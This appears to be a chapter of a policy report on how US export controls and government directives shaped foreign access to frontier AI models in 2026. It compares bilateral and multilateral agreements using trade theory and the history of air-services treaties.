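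The evidence about this particular jailbreak is much weaker. Anthropic found that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If so, a Chinese agency would have gained nothing from the jailbreak. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government gave no specific details of its concern in the directive.

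A nationality rule was also a poor remedy for a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The Commerce Department most likely chose one because export law was the tool it had available. The rule addressed the fault only because Anthropic could not apply it as written and had to block access for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set by statute. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product, because no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If it were enough, Anthropic thought, developers could hardly release new models at all.

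Other critics focused on strategy. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best models. Ball also told Axios that the decision made the strategy behind the American AI Exports Program irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The second point seems right, because a country that buys one of the programme's packages has good reason to worry if the US government can switch off the models in it overnight.

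Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". The administration denied any connection, although Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the two on social media. A US official said during the shutdown that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The dispute ended in roughly this way, which makes the security explanation more believable.

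### GPT-5.6 and release by request

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. On 26 June it announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

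A request of this kind can affect foreign customers in much the same way as an export control. It causes less disruption because nobody loses a model they already rely on, but it is harder to challenge because there may be no published order and the developer has formally made the decision. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that the longer American companies lacked a settled system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up.

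### Did Britain ask for an exemption?

The New York Post reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had asked for British citizens and companies to keep access to the two Anthropic models. A Trump administration official told the paper that an exemption even for a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to a repost of the story, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Telegraph's source close to President Trump put the chances of an exemption at zero.

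However, Starmer's spokesperson told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. Both accounts could be true if British officials lobbied only informally. The American position is clearer, since the official ruled out exemptions for any country.

Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 for everyone. An exemption would have helped Britain sooner, but it would also have singled Britain out for special treatment and given other allies a reason to ask for the same.

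### The "trusted partners" scheme

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. At the opening dinner, representatives of several member countries suggested to Lutnick that "trusted partners" should get access to the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The reports do not name the countries. The proposal was still vague, and a diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies.

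If the partners were countries, a government could negotiate once for all its hospitals, banks and power companies. If they were companies, the United States could admit a French bank and refuse its competitor, and the French government might have no part in the decision. Clubic argues that in either case, Washington would define partner status and could revoke it unilaterally.

French President Emmanuel Macron argued for wider access on commercial grounds, saying nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. He expected progress within weeks, according to Japan Today. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models so they could protect critical infrastructure. The White House replied only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

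The summit ended without an agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. By late 2026, there was no public sign that the scheme had been set up. The controls on Fable 5 ended two weeks after the summit, which probably removed much of the urgency.

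The White House runs a "trusted partner" programme for companies. Members get the most advanced models before the public does, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The programme's name suggests that it grew out of the June executive order, and it does not appear to give allied governments any role. The San Francisco Declaration of November does not provide for one either, since none of its five planned working groups is about access to models.

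### The European Union's talks

The EU wanted access to Mythos to study its risks. At Evian, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are interconnected. The Commission also objected that security measures should not discriminate against partners.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so the model the EU had obtained was already one version behind.

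Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and require developers to give it access, a legal power that most recipient states lack. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American executive order, but adds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The power would be of little use against an American export control, because a developer facing both an EU demand for access and an American licence requirement could satisfy both only if Washington granted the licence.

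### Britain's AI Security Institute and later models

Britain had better access than the EU, through its AI Security Institute (AISI). This government body tests new models, often before their release, and developers cooperate voluntarily. For example, AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Its access comes mainly from its expertise and relationships with developers, and proved less secure than it looked.

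Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations only. It was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the US government was behind this. Anthropic said only that it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

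The suspicion looked much stronger later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

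AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The policy would have allowed this if American testers had gone first, so it may have delayed British access more than it prevented it. A delay would still leave the institute less time to find dangers before a model reaches the public.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. If the report is right, Britain lost and regained a central part of its AI policy within a few weeks, and neither change required a public decision.

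Models with stronger safeguards have been easier to get. Anthropic offers the later *Claude Fable 5.2* to ordinary subscribers and through the main American cloud companies, so foreign customers can buy a very capable model, while the version with fewer safeguards goes to American organisations first. This hardly matters to most businesses, but it matters more to a foreign power company looking for flaws in its own security, because the safeguards also block some legitimate defensive work.

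### Who can grant access

Ordinarily, a foreign organisation mainly has to convince the developer to grant it access. Anthropic picked its Glasswing partners, designed the safeguards and decided which version to sell to whom. But a developer can only offer access that the US government tolerates. Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, which left open whether export law covers remote use of a model.

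Agreements between governments made little visible difference to access. Britain had signed its Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States nine months earlier but got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else. The UAE has a published regulation that names who can receive chips without a licence, but no ally is known to have anything similar for models.

The negotiation that restored access was between the US government and a company, not between two governments. RUSI describes the European leaders at Evian as trying to join it. RUSI also warns that without a common standard each developer has to negotiate alone, and that one in Anthropic's position has little power to refuse. Foreign customers have some indirect influence, because developers want their money and will probably argue for them, but this is a weak substitute for taking part in the negotiation.

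Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way to score jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. It hopes this could become the start of a template for global coordination. An agreed score could make sudden shutdowns less likely, since governments have no shared test for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. For now, the Commerce Department judges this itself. Lutnick's letter allows the department to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and none of the reported terms requires it to consult an ally first.

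## How bilateral bargains can block or prepare a common agreement

A common agreement could require the United States to consult its allies before it cuts off access to a model, but researchers disagree about whether today's bilateral deals make such an agreement more or less likely. Economists had much the same debate about trade in the 1990s, and most of the useful theory comes from their work.

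### Two views of bilateral AI deals

Weymouth expects selective deals and blocs to displace common rules, partly because companies inside them get markets, resources and stable regulation, and politicians get advanced technology that may help them stay in office. Countries outside these arrangements end up with less control over their own technology. Electricity and telecommunications eventually came under international regimes or regulated monopolies, but he thinks AI will be harder to bring under common rules because it develops faster than institutions adapt and mixes commercial and military uses in a way that perhaps only nuclear technology matches.

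This argument is stronger on why blocs form than on what they prevent. By Weymouth's own account, governments turned to blocs because the multilateral rules on digital trade were already weak. If so, ending the deals would not by itself produce a treaty.

Alayande and Turobov (2024), in *Technological progress and the new industrial policy*, make a more cautious version of the same claim. They argue that governments see AI as a zero-sum race and therefore prefer agreements between two or three states over working through the UN or the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That preference could undermine a unified regime, such as a UN agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But they accept that small agreements are quicker to make and easier to adapt, and recommend combining them with reform of the multilateral bodies.

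In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, Kushe and Mugdha (2025) consider trade agreements the only workable way to harmonise AI rules at present, because a single member can block progress at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the United States, the EU and China start from very different ideas about regulation. They argue that pairs of countries could try out binding rules, and a multilateral framework could later build on what worked.

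The proposals include two clauses on compute. Under the first, each party would give the other predictable, affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing resources "to the extent possible". Under the second, each would give notice before introducing new export controls on chips or computing equipment, except in urgent national security cases. The notice clause might have given Malaysia some warning of the November 2026 rule, but it would not have helped the foreign users of Anthropic's models, because it does not cover models and the Commerce Department would surely have called the case urgent.

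Little practice supports this view yet. Kushe and Mugdha count only 18 trade agreements that cover AI to some extent, mostly through unenforceable promises to cooperate. Australia and Singapore wrote the first separate article on AI in 2020. Kushe and Mugdha also cite WTO figures showing that only 2 percent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had any explicit AI provision by October 2025. The chip deals of 2025 and 2026 came about separately, and their published terms contain nothing like the clauses that Kushe and Mugdha want.

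### The case against a central institution

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that a central institution can be slow and brittle, yet both sides of the debate tend to compare bilateral deals with a multilateral agreement that works well. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the WTO. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 percent. The later round also covered harder subjects, such as services and patents, so the number of countries was not the only reason for the delay.

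They expect AI talks to be particularly slow. Governments find it hard to agree on a new technology when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments do. Both are true of AI. While the negotiators talk, the states with the technology can settle matters in practice.

Companies may find it easier to influence one central institution than many separate ones. That institution may also be unable to reform itself when the problem changes, and its existence makes it harder to start a better one. Cihon and colleagues think locking in a badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Lock-in is therefore a danger with multilateral agreements as well as bilateral ones.

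They also see large advantages in a good central body. Poor countries cannot afford to send experts to dozens of separate meetings, and a strong institution can influence policy well outside its own field. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules.

Cihon and colleagues describe how GATT and many bilateral, regional and sectoral trade treaties came together in the WTO. This supports the idea that separate deals can grow into common rules, but the process took decades, which is a long time to wait for rules on frontier AI.

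### When separate deals are cheaper

Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, explain when a leading state does better with one common agreement and when with many separate ones. In their model, a "founder" wants other states to change some policy and has to give each of them something in return. The change is a much greater burden for some states than for others. If the founder offers everyone the same terms, those terms have to satisfy the most reluctant state it wants to include, so the others get more than they needed to agree. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus". Separate deals avoid it, but the founder has to negotiate, monitor and enforce each one.

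For example, suppose three states would join in return for 2, 3 and 7. A common offer has to give each of them 7, which costs the founder 21. Separate offers cost it 12, so the member surplus is 9. Separate deals also leave the founder with three agreements to manage instead of one, so they are cheaper if the two extra agreements together cost less than 9 to manage. In general, with *n* partners and a management cost of *t* for each agreement, the founder prefers separate deals when the member surplus is greater than (*n* − 1) × *t*.

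In a chip deal, the supplier state founds the agreement and offers access to chips in return for a policy change, which might be removing Huawei equipment. Removal costs almost nothing in a country that has no such equipment and a great deal in one whose phone network depends on it. Because the cost varies so much, the supplier has a good reason to negotiate with each country separately.

If both the member surplus and the cost of managing agreements are high, the model predicts that the founder will offer general terms to the states that are easy to satisfy, add bilateral deals for some of the more reluctant ones, and leave out those that would cost too much. The US chip rules now look somewhat like this, with general licensing rules for most countries, a special arrangement for the UAE and very little for China. The general rules are an American regulation rather than a treaty, though,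 so other governments did not agree to them.

Thompson and Verdier conclude that bilateral and multilateral agreements can complement each other. Verdier had reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, where he considers bilateral diplomacy an efficient part of the multilateral regime. These conclusions are a strong objection to the idea that every bilateral deal must weaken common rules.

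Separate deals lose much of their advantage if the founder does not know what each state would accept. Every state then has a reason to exaggerate its costs. In the example, all three would claim to need 7, so the founder would still pay 21 and would also have to manage three agreements. Thompson and Verdier therefore expect hidden information to favour a common offer, which each state accepts or refuses. A recipient state that badly wants chips can try to hide this from Washington, but a large order to Nvidia would make its demand fairly clear.

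Thompson and Verdier note that countries negotiating investment treaties usually start from a "model" treaty, which makes each new deal easier to negotiate. A model chip agreement would presumably do the same and encourage the United States to sign more bilateral deals. But deals with the same wording would also be easier to merge, so the standard clauses that Kushe and Mugdha want could postpone a common agreement and still make it easier to write.

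Thompson and Verdier's model leaves out history, since the founder makes one offer to each state and no one has an earlier deal to protect. They accept that past choices explain some of the outcomes they studied, and they illustrate their theory with four areas of international law instead of testing it on a large sample. Their work explains why a supplier might start with separate deals, but not whether those deals would become locked in, which depends on what happens afterwards.

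### How a deal can hurt third parties

A bargain between two states can also reduce the value of what a third state has already negotiated. Bagwell and Staiger (1999), in *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT*, model this with three countries. A home country buys the same good from two foreign countries, A and B. The three start with an efficient agreement, meaning no change could help one government without hurting another. The home country and A then agree to lower their tariffs on each other's goods.

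B loses even if the home country keeps every promise about the tariff on B's goods. Goods from A are now cheaper for buyers in the home country, so B has to lower its prices to compete. Bagwell and Staiger show that, without further rules, the home country and A can always find a deal of this kind, whichever efficient agreement they start from. If B expects that such a deal could follow, it will be reluctant to concede much in the common agreement, which can weaken that agreement before anyone signs it.

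A most-favoured-nation rule partly protects B, because the home country has to give B the same lower tariff it gives A. But the home country and A can still choose tariffs that move world prices against B. Bagwell and Staiger find that the rule works if the negotiators must also follow reciprocity, which in GATT practice means that their imports and exports change by equal amounts. Together the two rules keep the price B faces the same, so its trade does not suffer.

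This solution would be hard to apply to chips. A chip deal can certainly hurt a third country, because factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips and a large order from the Gulf may leave other buyers waiting. But negotiators would find it much harder to weigh chips against the investment pledges and military help the UAE offered than to compare changes in imports and exports. Bagwell and Staiger also acknowledge that a most-favoured-nation rule excludes agreements that work best when they treat partners differently. This drawback could be serious for chips, since one country may be much better than another at stopping smuggling.

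A right to complain might be more realistic. GATT allows a government to challenge another government's lawful action if that action takes away the benefit of an earlier concession in a way it could not reasonably have expected. Bagwell and Staiger mention that the European Community used this procedure against parts of a bilateral agreement on semiconductors between the United States and Japan. Nothing comparable protects a country whose access to AI chips gets worse because of a deal between others.

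### Four routes to lock-in

States that already have good access may not want others to have it. The UAE can attract data centres partly because its approved companies can import chips without a licence, and it would lose this advantage if its neighbours had the same right. Companies can have similar interests. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Institutional Choice* (De Bièvre and van Ommeren, 2021) argues that firms with distinctive products often prefer separate national markets, and therefore bilateral trade deals. G42 may be in this position if it sells computing time across the region. Those who benefit from bilateral deals can resist a common agreement for a long time. Governments began negotiating airline routes in pairs eight decades ago and still negotiate many of them that way.

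Investment can also tie a state to its first deal by making it harder to switch to a common agreement later. The common agreement might require different security equipment or allow inspectors into buildings that the supplier's contract closes to them. The government may also have to retrain officials who learned the old rules. A modest improvement in terms may not justify these changes, even if the government would have preferred the common agreement at the start. Money already spent on a data centre should not affect the decision, because the government cannot recover it either way.

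The state at the hub may prefer to keep its partners separate. This way it avoids giving them the member surplus, and Thompson and Verdier note that it can also make concessions more privately, without justifying each one to all the others. Developing countries can resist pressure better when they negotiate as a group. However, Thompson and Verdier point out that powerful states do not always divide their partners, because separate negotiations take up their time and money too. A powerful state can also threaten to negotiate separately to get better terms in a multilateral agreement.

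Incompatible rules are another obstacle, since states may be unable to join a common agreement without breaking an earlier promise. Suppose one recipient has promised the United States not to let Chinese companies use its data centres, while another has promised China equal treatment. A common rule on customers would put at least one of them in breach. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to weigh the danger that companies will move to places with weaker rules against the drawbacks of having many different rules. This may lead countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, but he thinks differing interests will make wider harmonisation difficult.

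Environmental law shows how long a conflict of this kind can last. Cihon and colleagues describe how the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of the chemicals that damaged it. These gases also warm the climate, which other treaties were meant to prevent. Governments agreed the protocol in 1987 and took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment to fix the problem. All of these treaties were multilateral, so bilateral deals are only one possible source of incompatible rules.

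### When outsiders ask to join

Deals that exclude some countries can also give those countries a reason to join. The economist Richard Baldwin described this process for trade in his domino theory, developed in the 1990s. When several countries form a trade bloc, exporters outside it lose business to competitors inside, and companies may move their factories into the bloc. The exporters then press their government to join. If it does, the bloc grows and the remaining outsiders lose even more, which can persuade the next government to join. The process stops when the remaining countries see political drawbacks to joining that outweigh the gains.

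Economists have asked whether trade blocs are, in Jagdish Bhagwati's terms, "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for free trade. Baldwin (2008), in *Big-Think Regionalism*, recalls Paul Krugman's fear that regional deals would upset the political balance behind GATT. Larry Summers thought such deals were as likely to speed up general liberalisation as to slow it down. Baldwin considers Summers closer to the truth, because the GATT round that had stalled in 1990 ended successfully in 1994 while regional deals were spreading. One success does not prove that the deals helped, and economists have since looked for better evidence in tariff data.

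Baldwin also discusses a proof by the economists Murray Kemp and Henry Wan that a trade bloc can benefit its members without harming anyone else. The members adjust their external tariffs so that their trade with outsiders stays the same, and then remove the barriers among themselves. Real trade blocs do not do this, but the proof shows that the harm to outsiders depends on a bloc's terms. Countries making a chip agreement could promise not to reduce supplies to other countries.

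Overlapping deals may themselves create pressure for a common agreement. *Multilateralising regionalism* (Baldwin, 2009) treats the tangle of trade agreements, which economists call a "spaghetti bowl", as a possible route to global free trade. In AI, a cloud company that has to check its customers in five different ways in five countries might well lobby for a single set of checks.

The domino theory has some support in AI so far, since Pax Silica more than tripled its signatories in its first eight months. But membership does not guarantee access to chips, as Singapore discovered, so governments may have joined mostly for good relations with Washington. A bloc also cannot grow this way if it will not admit new members, as the lack of progress on the G7 "trusted partners" proposal suggests.

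An outsider may also ask for its own bilateral deal instead of joining an existing group. Saudi Arabia, for example, could ask Washington for an exemption like the UAE's. The United States would then have one more partner, but there would still be no common agreement. A group that attracts new members might still stop growing once every friend of the United States has joined, leaving China and its partners outside. Later members would probably also have to accept terms that the first members wrote.

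### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how these forces can interact. A supplier state has separate deals with three recipient states. Each recipient gets a benefit of 5 from its deal, and the supplier gets 9 in total. A common agreement would give each recipient 6 and the supplier 15, perhaps because one inspection system would replace three. Switching would reduce each recipient's benefit by 2, and all four states would have to consent to the common agreement.

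| Arrangement | Each recipient | Supplier | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deals | 5 | 9 | 24 |
| Common agreement, ignoring switching costs | 6 | 15 | 33 |
| Common agreement, after switching costs | 4 | 15 | 27 |
| The same, if the supplier pays each recipient 1.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 27 |

Each recipient refuses at first, because it has 5 now and would have only 4 after switching. But the supplier would gain 6 from the common agreement, so it can pay each recipient slightly more than 1, or a little over 3 in total, and still be better off. The old deals make the common agreement more expensive for the supplier but do not prevent it.

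Recipients have to believe that the supplier will deliver what it promised in return. They might doubt this if the promise is extra chips next year and the supplier can change its export rules overnight. A recipient might reasonably demand the chips in advance, or refuse the deal.

Now suppose the deals lapse and a recipient without one can get only 2, perhaps by using older chips. It gets 4 from the common agreement after switching costs, so it joins without any payment. This works only if the supplier wants the common agreement enough to let the deals end. If the supplier offers to renew them on the old terms, each recipient will prefer to keep its 5.

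If the supplier earns 17 from separate deals instead of 9, the supplier itself blocks the common agreement, because joining would leave it 2 worse off. The recipients cannot compensate it for this loss, because they would also be worse off under the common agreement.

They could have done so before anyone signed a deal. With no switching costs, the common agreement would have given each recipient 1 more than a separate deal, and their combined gain of 3 would have been enough to compensate the supplier for its loss of 2. The deals have therefore blocked a better agreement, which is lock-in in the strict sense. If the supplier could have earned 19 from separate deals, the recipients could never have compensated it enough. Its interests would then have blocked the common agreement from the beginning, even if no one had signed a bilateral deal.

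For bilateral deals to lock out a common agreement, three conditions have to hold at the same time:

1. At least one state whose consent is necessary does better under the existing deals than under the common agreement, after paying any switching costs.
2. The states that would gain from the common agreement cannot compensate that state, or it does not trust them to do so.
3. The deals keep their value until a common agreement is on offer, either because they last long enough or because the supplier renews them.

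The third condition may be harder to meet for AI than for most older technologies, because chips and models go out of date quickly. The first condition depends partly on how many states have to agree. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a "critical mass" of countries could start without the rest. A satisfied recipient could then stay out but could not stop the others. The supplier could still block an agreement on access to its chips, because the other members cannot issue its export licences.

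## Air services since 1944

At the 1944 Chicago conference, governments agreed on a common treaty on navigation and safety, which almost every state has since joined, but they failed to agree on airline routes. They have exchanged routes in pairs since then, so air transport has a long record of how an industry develops under bilateral deals.

### The Chicago Conference

In November 1944, delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago, at the invitation of the United States, to plan civil aviation after the war. They had little trouble with technical rules, because every government gained from common standards. An aircraft may have to land in any country, and its crew must recognise the signals there. In five weeks the delegates drafted 188 pages of standards on subjects such as airworthiness, crew licences and air traffic control.

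Sovereignty caused little dispute either. The Paris Convention of 1919 had already recognised it, and after years of bombing few governments wanted foreign aircraft overhead without permission. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, an airline needs a state's permission to run a scheduled international service over or into that state's territory. *Airspace sovereignty in the Chicago Regime* (Truxal, 2019) treats these two articles as the legal basis for exchanging routes.

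The delegates could not agree on the terms of that exchange. *The Patchwork in the Sky* (Moulds, 2022) describes four rival proposals. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international authority to own the aircraft and fly the main international routes. Canada wanted regional councils to license airlines, and Britain wanted international regulation of routes. The United States wanted airlines to compete with few restrictions and opposed any international body with power over routes or fares.

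These positions closely reflected each country's strengths. American factories had built transport aircraft during the war while British ones concentrated on fighters and bombers, so American airlines would probably have dominated an open market. But Britain and the Commonwealth controlled many of the places where long-distance flights had to land. President Roosevelt appealed directly to Winston Churchill and hinted that Congress might become less generous with wartime aid. Churchill told his delegation to settle only the technical arrangements.

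The Chicago Convention, which now has 193 parties, leaves out commercial routes because governments' interests were too far apart for them to agree. The post-war network of bilateral deals did not yet exist, so it cannot explain that failure.

### The five freedoms of the air

A "freedom of the air" is a right that one state grants to the airlines of another. The first five, with a Dutch airline as the example, are:

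1. To fly across the state's territory without landing, as when the airline crosses Canada on its way to Los Angeles.
2. To land there for a purpose other than picking up or dropping off traffic, such as refuelling.
3. To bring passengers or cargo there from the airline's home country, for example from Amsterdam to New York.
4. To take passengers or cargo from there to the home country, for example from New York to Amsterdam.
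5. To carry passengers or cargo between that state and a third one, as when the flight from Amsterdam continues from New York to Mexico City and takes on new passengers in New York.

The fifth freedom was the hardest to agree on in 1944. The Dutch airline in the example would take passengers whom American and Mexican airlines could have carried. But aircraft then had to stop often on long routes, and an airline that could not sell the empty seats at each stop might lose money on the whole flight.

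The conference put the first two freedoms into a separate treaty, the International Air Services Transit Agreement, which has 134 parties. It has been fairly successful, although Russia, China, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, which have some of the world's largest airspaces, are not parties. Canada left in 1988.

### The Bermuda model

The United States and Britain settled their differences in Bermuda in February 1946. Britain feared a price war, so the two governments agreed that airlines would set fares together through their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), subject to government approval. In return, Britain dropped its demand to fix the number of flights in advance and let American airlines carry fifth-freedom passengers on many routes.

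The agreement named the routes and let each government designate the airlines that would fly them. Either government could refuse an airline if nationals of the other country did not substantially own and effectively control it. The two countries also agreed to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness and crew licences, and set up a procedure for disputes.

The United States used this text as a blueprint for agreements with other countries, and many governments copied it. Truxal cites an estimate that more than 3,000 bilateral air service agreements are in force. Most states still follow one of the two Bermuda models, according to *Beyond the bilateral paradigm* (2017), an article by the airports' trade association ACI. Some older agreements regulated fares, seats and the number of airlines, and a few covered city ticket offices or even the size of the sandwiches on board.

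Governments have mostly kept their air services agreements separate, although the WTO's secretariat found in 2006 that they were very similar. Governments bargain over which cities an airline can serve and how often, and these terms differ between agreements. Those differences have probably always been a bigger obstacle to combining them than the wording.

### Britain renegotiates, 1976–77

By the 1970s the British government thought the Bermuda agreement favoured American airlines. They carried more transatlantic traffic than British airlines, and they could pick up passengers in London and fly them on to other countries. Either side could withdraw on a year's notice, and Britain gave notice in June 1976.

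Britain and the United States had until 22 June 1977 to agree on a replacement. Without one, their airlines would have lost the treaty right to fly between the two countries. Britain wanted a roughly equal share of the traffic, limits on the number of seats, only one airline from each country on most routes, and fewer fifth-freedom rights for American airlines. The United States wanted to keep competition between several airlines and opposed fixing capacity in advance.

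The negotiators reached a deal only as the deadline arrived, and the governments signed it on 23 July. Under this agreement, known as Bermuda II, the United States gave up most of its rights to carry passengers onwards from London. It also accepted a procedure for reviewing how many seats airlines offered across the Atlantic, and a limit of one airline from each country on most routes and two on those from London to New York and Los Angeles. Britain did not get a guaranteed half of the traffic, but both countries' airlines gained new direct routes between London and American cities.

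Britain had leverage because American airlines needed London, though both countries would have suffered if flights had stopped. But the result was another bilateral agreement, Bermuda II, which Truxal considers far more restrictive than the first. Two governments could rewrite their deal within a year, while a common agreement would have required many more governments to act before the deadline. Bermuda II remained in force until 2008, so an agreement that is easy to end can evidently last for decades if each government expects the alternative to be worse.

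### Like-for-like exchange and the ownership rule

Governments treat access to their own market as something to trade. If a government opened its routes to everyone, it would have little left to offer countries that kept theirs closed. Welch Pogue, who headed the American aviation regulator in 1944, thought access to the United States was too valuable a bargaining tool to give up in a multilateral agreement. Many governments still reason this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that administers the Chicago Convention, recorded this view in its *Report of the Survey on Barriers to Market Access and Foreign Investment* (2025), in which several respondents stressed that they should use traffic rights as leverage and insist on reciprocity.

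The ownership rule stops outsiders from benefiting from such an exchange. Suppose the United States and the Netherlands give each other's airlines unlimited access. Without the rule, Brazilian investors could set up an airline in Amsterdam and fly to New York, while Brazil kept American airlines out. The rule lets the United States refuse that airline because its owners are not Dutch.

This makes it difficult for an airline to buy another one abroad, since the acquired airline could lose its routes. British Airways and Iberia merged in 2010 but still operate as separate carriers, with aircraft registered in Britain and Spain. Other airlines have formed alliances in which they sell seats on each other's flights. According to FlightGlobal, the economist Rigas Doganis called alliances a "poor substitute" for integrated networks and thought the ownership rule encouraged state subsidies and bailouts.

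When Britain left the EU, the Irish airline Ryanair stopped British nationals from buying its ordinary shares and removed the voting rights from the shares they already held, so that it would still count as an EU airline under the rule. The British airline easyJet set up a subsidiary in Austria for the same reason.

A country that dislikes the rule cannot easily abandon it alone. If it lets foreigners buy its airlines, each of its partners may refuse to admit those airlines, so it first has to persuade many governments to change their agreements. This is probably the strongest case of lock-in in air transport. The rule also prevents the growth of multinational airlines, which would have good reason to lobby for common rules, and protects national airlines, which often oppose such rules.

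### Attempts at a common agreement

The first attempt was the International Air Transport Agreement of 1944, which covered all five freedoms. It came into force with 17 signatories, including the United States, but most countries would not give fifth-freedom rights to everyone. The United States withdrew soon after finding a workable alternative in Bermuda. Only 11 states are parties today.

ICAO then held talks in Geneva in November 1947, where the 30 states attending again disagreed about the fifth freedom and how many seats airlines could offer. Truxal quotes the air lawyer D. Goedhuis, who blamed governments for considering only the short-term interests of their own airlines. In the end, the delegates accepted that each state alone should decide on its route agreements.

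Trade negotiators mostly left air services alone. They excluded air transport from GATT in 1947 because an aviation organisation was supposed to deal with it. Governments took up the issue again when they negotiated the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which took effect in 1995. Its most-favoured-nation rule would have required a country that opened its routes to one member to open them to all, including members that offered nothing in return.

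The negotiators decided to keep their bilateral agreements. Moulds reports that heavy domestic lobbying and concerns about national security influenced some governments, including the American one. The services agreement's annex on air transport covers aircraft repair, the marketing of flights and computer reservation systems, but explicitly excludes traffic rights. WTO members have to review the annex at least every five years. In the first review, which began in 2000, they could not agree on whether to extend it. In this case, the existing deals probably made a common agreement harder to reach, because governments already had a system they preferred to keep.

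In 2001 the United States, Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Multilateral Agreement on the Liberalization of International Air Transportation (MALIAT). It requires nationals of an airline's home state to control the airline but not to own most of it, so foreigners can invest more. Each country can still keep stricter ownership limits in its own law. The Cook Islands, Peru, Samoa and Tonga joined later, but Peru and Samoa have left, and no state has signed since 2006.

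Most of MALIAT's members have small domestic markets, so flying within them is worth little to a foreign airline. The United States is the exception, but it was already offering similar access through bilateral agreements. A country that wanted its airlines to fly freely to the United States therefore had little reason to open its routes to the other members as well.

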